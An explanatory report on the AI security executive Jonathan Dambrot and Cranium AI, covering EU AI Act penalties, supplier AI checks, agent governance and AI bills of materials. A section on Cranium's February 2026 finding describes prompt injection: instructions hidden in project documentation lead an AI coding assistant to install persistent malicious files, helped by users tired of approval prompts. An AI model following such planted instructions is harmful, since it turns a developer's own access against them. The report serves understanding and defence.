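Dambrot compared the EU AI Act's fines with those under GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to show why companies should prepare for the AI Act. He said GDPR had "a lot of teeth", with fines of 4% of turnover, and that non-compliance with the AI Act would cost 7%. Both percentages are correct as maximum fines, but each law also sets lower maximums for less serious breaches. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces the AI Act's original scale, and *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets out GDPR's. For large companies,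 the limit is the higher of the two amounts in each row.

| Law | Type of breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Using AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act | Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act | Giving authorities false or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| GDPR | Core principles, individuals' rights, transfers abroad | €20 million or 4% |
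| GDPR | Many organisational duties, including data security | €10 million or 2% |

The 7% applies only to banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine of them, including social scoring, manipulating people in harmful ways and scraping the internet for pictures to build facial recognition databases. Most businesses are unlikely to do these things by accident, but emotion recognition at work is also banned, and a call centre could easily buy software that judges its employees' moods from their voices.

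Most of what Dambrot talks about falls under the 3% limit. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning and model evasion, and a developer that neglects this faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. Dambrot's listeners probably had €140 million in mind. The highest GDPR fine for the same company would be €80 million, so for the breaches that Cranium's customers are most likely to commit, the AI Act's limit is lower than the GDPR limit he compared it with. Unlike GDPR, the AI Act also limits small firms' fines to a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, so a startup with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €350,000 even for a banned practice.

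The timetable has also slipped since he spoke. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Most of the Act's remaining rules began to apply in August 2026.

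One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act, so without them companies have more trouble knowing how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

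Dambrot had warned that many companies started to comply with GDPR only after it took effect, and fell behind as a result. Companies that prepared early for the AI Act's high-risk rules have so far gained less than he suggested, because they did the work without the standards and the deadline was then postponed. Those that waited may even avoid some of the rules, because a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Early preparation made more sense for the bans, which took effect seven months after the podcast and carry the 7% fine.

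He had also told Infinum that new AI rules would keep coming "unabated" around the world, and gave President Biden's executive order as one example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

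## What he has said since 2025, and how others received his views

Since 2025, Dambrot's public comments have mostly been a sentence or two in press releases about a partnership, a product or an acquisition. The main exception is a 24-minute video conversation with KPMG from August 2025. He does not seem to have published a signed column in Forbes or elsewhere in these two years. He has explained his reasons less than he did on the podcasts. His emphasis has moved from finding a company's AI to controlling what it does.

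### Know Your AI

In July 2025, Cranium and Supply Wisdom (2025) announced a joint service called Know Your AI. Supply Wisdom sells continuous information about risks at suppliers, which is close to what Dambrot did at Prevalent. The service would let a business check both its own AI and the AI its suppliers use. Dambrot said that "AI doesn't live in a vacuum" and that a company is exposed if it doesn't know where its suppliers' models come from or how they are behaving in real time. The two companies planned to launch the service in the last quarter of 2025.

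The name comes from "know your customer", the checks that banks must carry out to keep out money launderers. Before opening an account for a business, a bank must establish who the customer is, who really owns it and what the account is for. It then watches for payments that don't fit what it has learned. If a corner bakery starts receiving large transfers from abroad, the bank should find out why, and may have to report them.

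The analogy works well for ownership. A shell company has an owner behind it, and a supplier's AI product often has another company's model behind it. Suppose an insurer wants to buy software that reads medical claims and recommends which ones to pay. Cranium and Supply Wisdom promised to map a model's origin, its training data and the setting in which it runs, and to test it for weaknesses. The insurer's questions to the supplier might be:

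- Which company made the underlying model, and which version does the product use?
- What data went into training it, and did that include other insurers' patient records?
- Where does the model run, and which other systems can it reach?
- Who last tried to attack it, and what did they find?

The analogy is weaker after the check, because a bank customer's identity rarely changes, while a supplier can replace its model overnight and keep the product's name. If the supplier does this six times a year and the insurer tests once a year, the insurer will never test most of the versions it relies on.

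Dambrot has recommended continuous monitoring of suppliers since 2018. A bank holds the account and can monitor every payment, but the insurer sees only the recommendations the software returns. The insurer could run a few hundred old claims with known correct decisions through the software every night. This would probably reveal a new version that had become much stricter, but like other ordinary tests, it would miss a backdoor.

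Banks also have legal backing and can turn a customer away. An insurer's supplier may use a model from one of a handful of large AI developers. If the developer won't describe its training data, the insurer can only accept that or buy something else. A good contract would help, for example by requiring notice before each change of model and letting the insurer test the new model.

The law firm Lowenstein raised the same problem in its *RSAC Conference 2026 AI Governance Evidence Exhibitor Cheat Sheet* (2026). The cheat sheet suggests that visitors ask vendors how a customer would know whether a system's behaviour had changed if the vendor updated the model that night. It lists three products under that question and Cranium elsewhere, among companies that find AI systems and check their security settings. This may only reflect what Cranium was best known for, since Know Your AI was supposed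 to cover suppliers' models as well.

### From finding AI to controlling agents

In KPMG's *AI Governance in the Agentic Era* (2025), Dambrot discussed AI agents with Kelly Combs, a managing director at KPMG, which owns part of Cranium. The summary that accompanies getAbstract's *AI Governance in the Agentic Era* (2025) includes the takeaway that steering committees often cannot enforce their policies once AI systems are in use at scale. The summary doesn't attribute this point to either speaker, but the point qualifies the 2023 practitioners' guide, which had recommended such a committee. For example, a committee might approve an agent that handles refunds and limit each refund to $100. If the committee meets once a month, the agent could issue thousands of refunds between meetings, so software has to block any refund above the limit.

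Dambrot himself made a similar point in May 2026, when Cranium AI announced a partnership with ISTARI, a security advisory firm founded by the Singaporean state investor Temasek. He said that businesses "don't just need visibility into their AI" but also have to secure and govern it at scale. In 2023, visibility had been the first part of his program and the reason for most of the other parts. The change makes sense for agents, which can do damage even while their owner is monitoring them, and it also matches what Cranium now sells.

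In *Istari launches AI security managed operations with Cranium*, Lagonsin (2026) reported on the service that followed in August. Dambrot told customers that AI adoption was "outpacing the governance processes built to support it". He gave no figures, and the claim would be hard to test without an agreed measure of governance.

The design of the service is more informative than his statement. Cranium and ISTARI review what they call a governed use case, which is the combination of people, models, agents, data and tools behind a piece of work. This unit suits agents because the danger depends on what an agent can access. An agent that reads invoices and flags errors can waste an accountant's time, but with access to the payment system it could also send money to a fraudster. An inventory that listed only the model would have the same entry in both cases.

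Under the service, riskier uses need more sign-off. Once a system is running, Cranium's software checks prompts, answers and agents' actions against the customer's policy in real time, and ISTARI's analysts handle the alerts. Customers can have ISTARI only advise them or let it act for them within agreed limits. Getting started takes eight to 12 weeks, which is a long time if adoption is moving as fast as Dambrot described.

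In May 2026, Cranium AI also bought Aiceberg, which specialises in securing AI agents. The company promised tools that would keep autonomous agents within safety and ethical limits. Dambrot's own statement about the deal was general enough that it could describe almost any security product. He did not mention agents, and said the combined company would provide "the foundational trust layer that every enterprise needs".

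### A company's own AI as a way in

Cranium's most specific warning about agents came in February 2026 from Daniel Carroll, then its chief technology officer. The company had found that an attacker could hide instructions in a software project's ordinary documentation. An AI coding assistant that read the documentation might follow the instructions and install malicious files, which would still be there the next time the developer opened the program. This is prompt injection, the attack Dambrot left out in 2023, and the results are more serious here because the assistant can act.

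Many coding assistants ask a person to approve risky steps. Cranium argued that this often fails because people get tired of repeated requests and pay less attention to code outside their expertise. It recommended reviewing outside projects before opening them in an AI tool and preventing assistants from running automation files from untrusted sources. It also released free software that checks whether a developer is at risk.

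John Cranney of Secure Code Warrior, which helps developers write safer code, shared Cranium's concern. Two months earlier, he had told Fortune (2025) that coding agents work with the same access as the developer who runs them. He added that no model provider had solved prompt injection, so each new source of input gives attackers another possible way in. His employer also benefits from this concern, but any buyer can easily check his point about access.

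These warnings support Dambrot's argument, which he has made since 2021, that a company has to protect its AI as well as its other systems. They give less support to the idea that a company should start with an inventory. A company can know which coding assistants its developers use and still be open to this attack, so it is more useful to ask what an attacker could do with an assistant.

### Responses to Dambrot himself

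Direct criticism of Dambrot is scarce. The people who have responded to him by name are mostly his hosts, and they liked what he said. Infinum called him an "AI security pioneer" and wrote that the idea for Cranium came from his estimate of how many companies were unprepared for AI. That can't be right, because he made the estimate while correcting a survey about plans for 2024, and he dates the idea to June 2021.

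Brett (2025), in *The Cranium Method*, treated the podcast episode with Dambrot as a lesson in selling. He admired how Cranium had turned anxiety about AI into demand for its product. A critic could object that a business that profits from fear has little reason to reduce it. Dambrot had said on the podcast that he had "never seen more fear around any type of technology than AI", a remark that opens the publisher's other write-up, *From Big Four to AI Security Pioneer*. He thought the fear would turn into something really bad unless people solved the problem properly. But his claim the following year that no one knows if their AI is secure was unlikely to calm anyone.

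Neither Combs nor Caitlin Fennessy, who shared his RSA session in 2024, seems to have published an assessment of his arguments. Among reporters, Lagonsin came closest to scepticism, saying that the promise to bring scattered responsibilities together was probably part of the sales pitch.

Two other websites add little independent assessment. NHI Mgmt Group labels its piece on the ISTARI partnership "independent analysis", but its summary doesn't discuss Dambrot and agrees with the companies that visibility alone isn't enough. BriefGlance's *Cranium AI Buys Aiceberg to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has an "Expert Consensus" box containing speculation about what experts "would likely conclude", without naming any.

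Biographies of Dambrot are also weak evidence of how others received his views. Cryptologic Foundation's *Jonathan Dambrot* and Shared Assessments' *Jonathan Dambrot* both call him a visionary, but their sentences about his years at Prevalent are nearly identical, so he or Cranium probably supplied the text.

Cranium's *Full Visibility and Control for Enterprise AI* also lists the company's awards. The research firm Gartner named it a "Cool Vendor" in AI cybersecurity governance and included it in 11 reports on emerging technologies. TAG Infosphere put it among the top five AI security vendors of 2025, and Fortune and the investment firm Evolution Equity Partners put it among the top 50 cybersecurity companies. The trade publication CRN recognised it as a startup and for its support of resellers. These awards suggest that people who follow the market take the company seriously, but none of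 them is a judgment on whether Dambrot's arguments are right.

In December 2025, techpartner.news' *Telstra signs Cranium for AI security and third party governance* (2025) reported that the Australian telecoms company Telstra had become a paying customer of Cranium. A paying customer is usually better evidence than an award, but this one had a link to an investor, because Telstra's venture capital affiliate had led Cranium's $25 million funding round in 2023 (techpartner.news misdates it to October 2025).

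### Independent work on AI bills of materials

Specialists with no apparent connection to Cranium have examined one idea Dambrot promotes, the AI bill of materials (AI BOM). In early 2024 the US Army asked for advice on producing these lists automatically for its intelligence and electronic warfare systems. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, summarised its answer in *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*. The company thought an AI BOM would record useful information that an ordinary software bill of materials leaves out, such as raw datasets and training settings.

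Trail of Bits also warned that an AI BOM is not a full security audit. In one example, an attacker controls the order of a model's training data. A model adjusts a little after each batch of examples, so the order can affect the result even if every example is genuine. The AI BOM would list the correct dataset but would not reveal the attack. Trail of Bits recommended other checks, such as searching the data for anomalies, and wanted the list to cover hardware too, because the specialised chips that run AI can leak data.

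The tools were also immature. Nobody had a good database of weaknesses specific to AI, so software that read an AI BOM had little to check it against. Trail of Bits thought practical tools for automatically tracing where data came from were years away.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Driving AI Transparency*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman had previously led the US government's work on software bills of materials. They believe organisations will need AI BOMs to manage supply chain risks. Their draft legislation suggests 21 details for officials to consider, including each model's version, supplier and licence.

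Two of these details could help in an emergency. An integrity reference can be a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file is altered. The lineage entry names the earlier model that a developer used to make the current one. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a free model that thousands of companies have downloaded. A company could search its AI BOMs for the hash and find every exact copy, even renamed ones. Copies that a developer had trained further would have different hashes, but their lineage entries would lead back to the bad model. Hashes are less useful when a supplier runs the model on its own servers, because the customer doesn't have the file to check.

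Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that AI BOMs will often lack details of where the training data came from for the most widely used models, because many of the largest developers treat that data as a trade secret. They want suppliers to record such a gap as a "known unknown" instead of leaving out the field. They also acknowledge that an AI BOM describes what a system consists of and can't fully capture its behaviour at a given moment. This is a serious limit for agents, which may start up for a single task, use outside tools with a user's authority and then disappear. Addressing Dambrot's concern about how suppliers' models behave in real time therefore requires more than the AI BOM Cranium generates.

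Adoption has been slow, partly because there is no agreement on what a basic list must contain. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published 48 "minimum elements" but said they were not mandatory. The lack of a format was a weakness of the practitioners' guide, but it is no longer the main obstacle because two widely used technical formats can already hold much of the information. Buyers still don't know what to ask for, suppliers risk getting a different request from every customer, and software companies can't be sure which features to build.

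A law that required AI BOMs immediately could make the confusion worse, while voluntary talks without a deadline could go on for years. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want a working group to agree on the minimum contents while governments commit to a timetable. Their draft allows about two years: 540 days for officials to settle the contents and another 180 to put the requirement into purchasing rules. Until then, suppliers would keep their own inventories and answer questions about them. Customers would again depend on what suppliers told them, though contract and false-claims laws would give suppliers some reason to be truthful.

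Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that the advice in the main talks and other sessions at the 2026 RSA Conference often amounted to "You have to secure AI!", and that vendors had added mentions of agents to messages that could have been years old. Forrester was describing the conference in general, and Lowenstein's list suggests that Cranium had no stand there. But Dambrot's 2026 statements are open to the same objection because, unlike his 2023 program, they don't tell a security chief what practical steps to take.

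Forrester also found that AI BOMs were "still finding their place". Vendors that check the security of AI systems mainly presented AI BOMs as a way for companies to list and govern their own AI, and focused less on helping buyers see the risks in a supplier's product. Audience members were still asking how an AI BOM differs from a model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and limitations.
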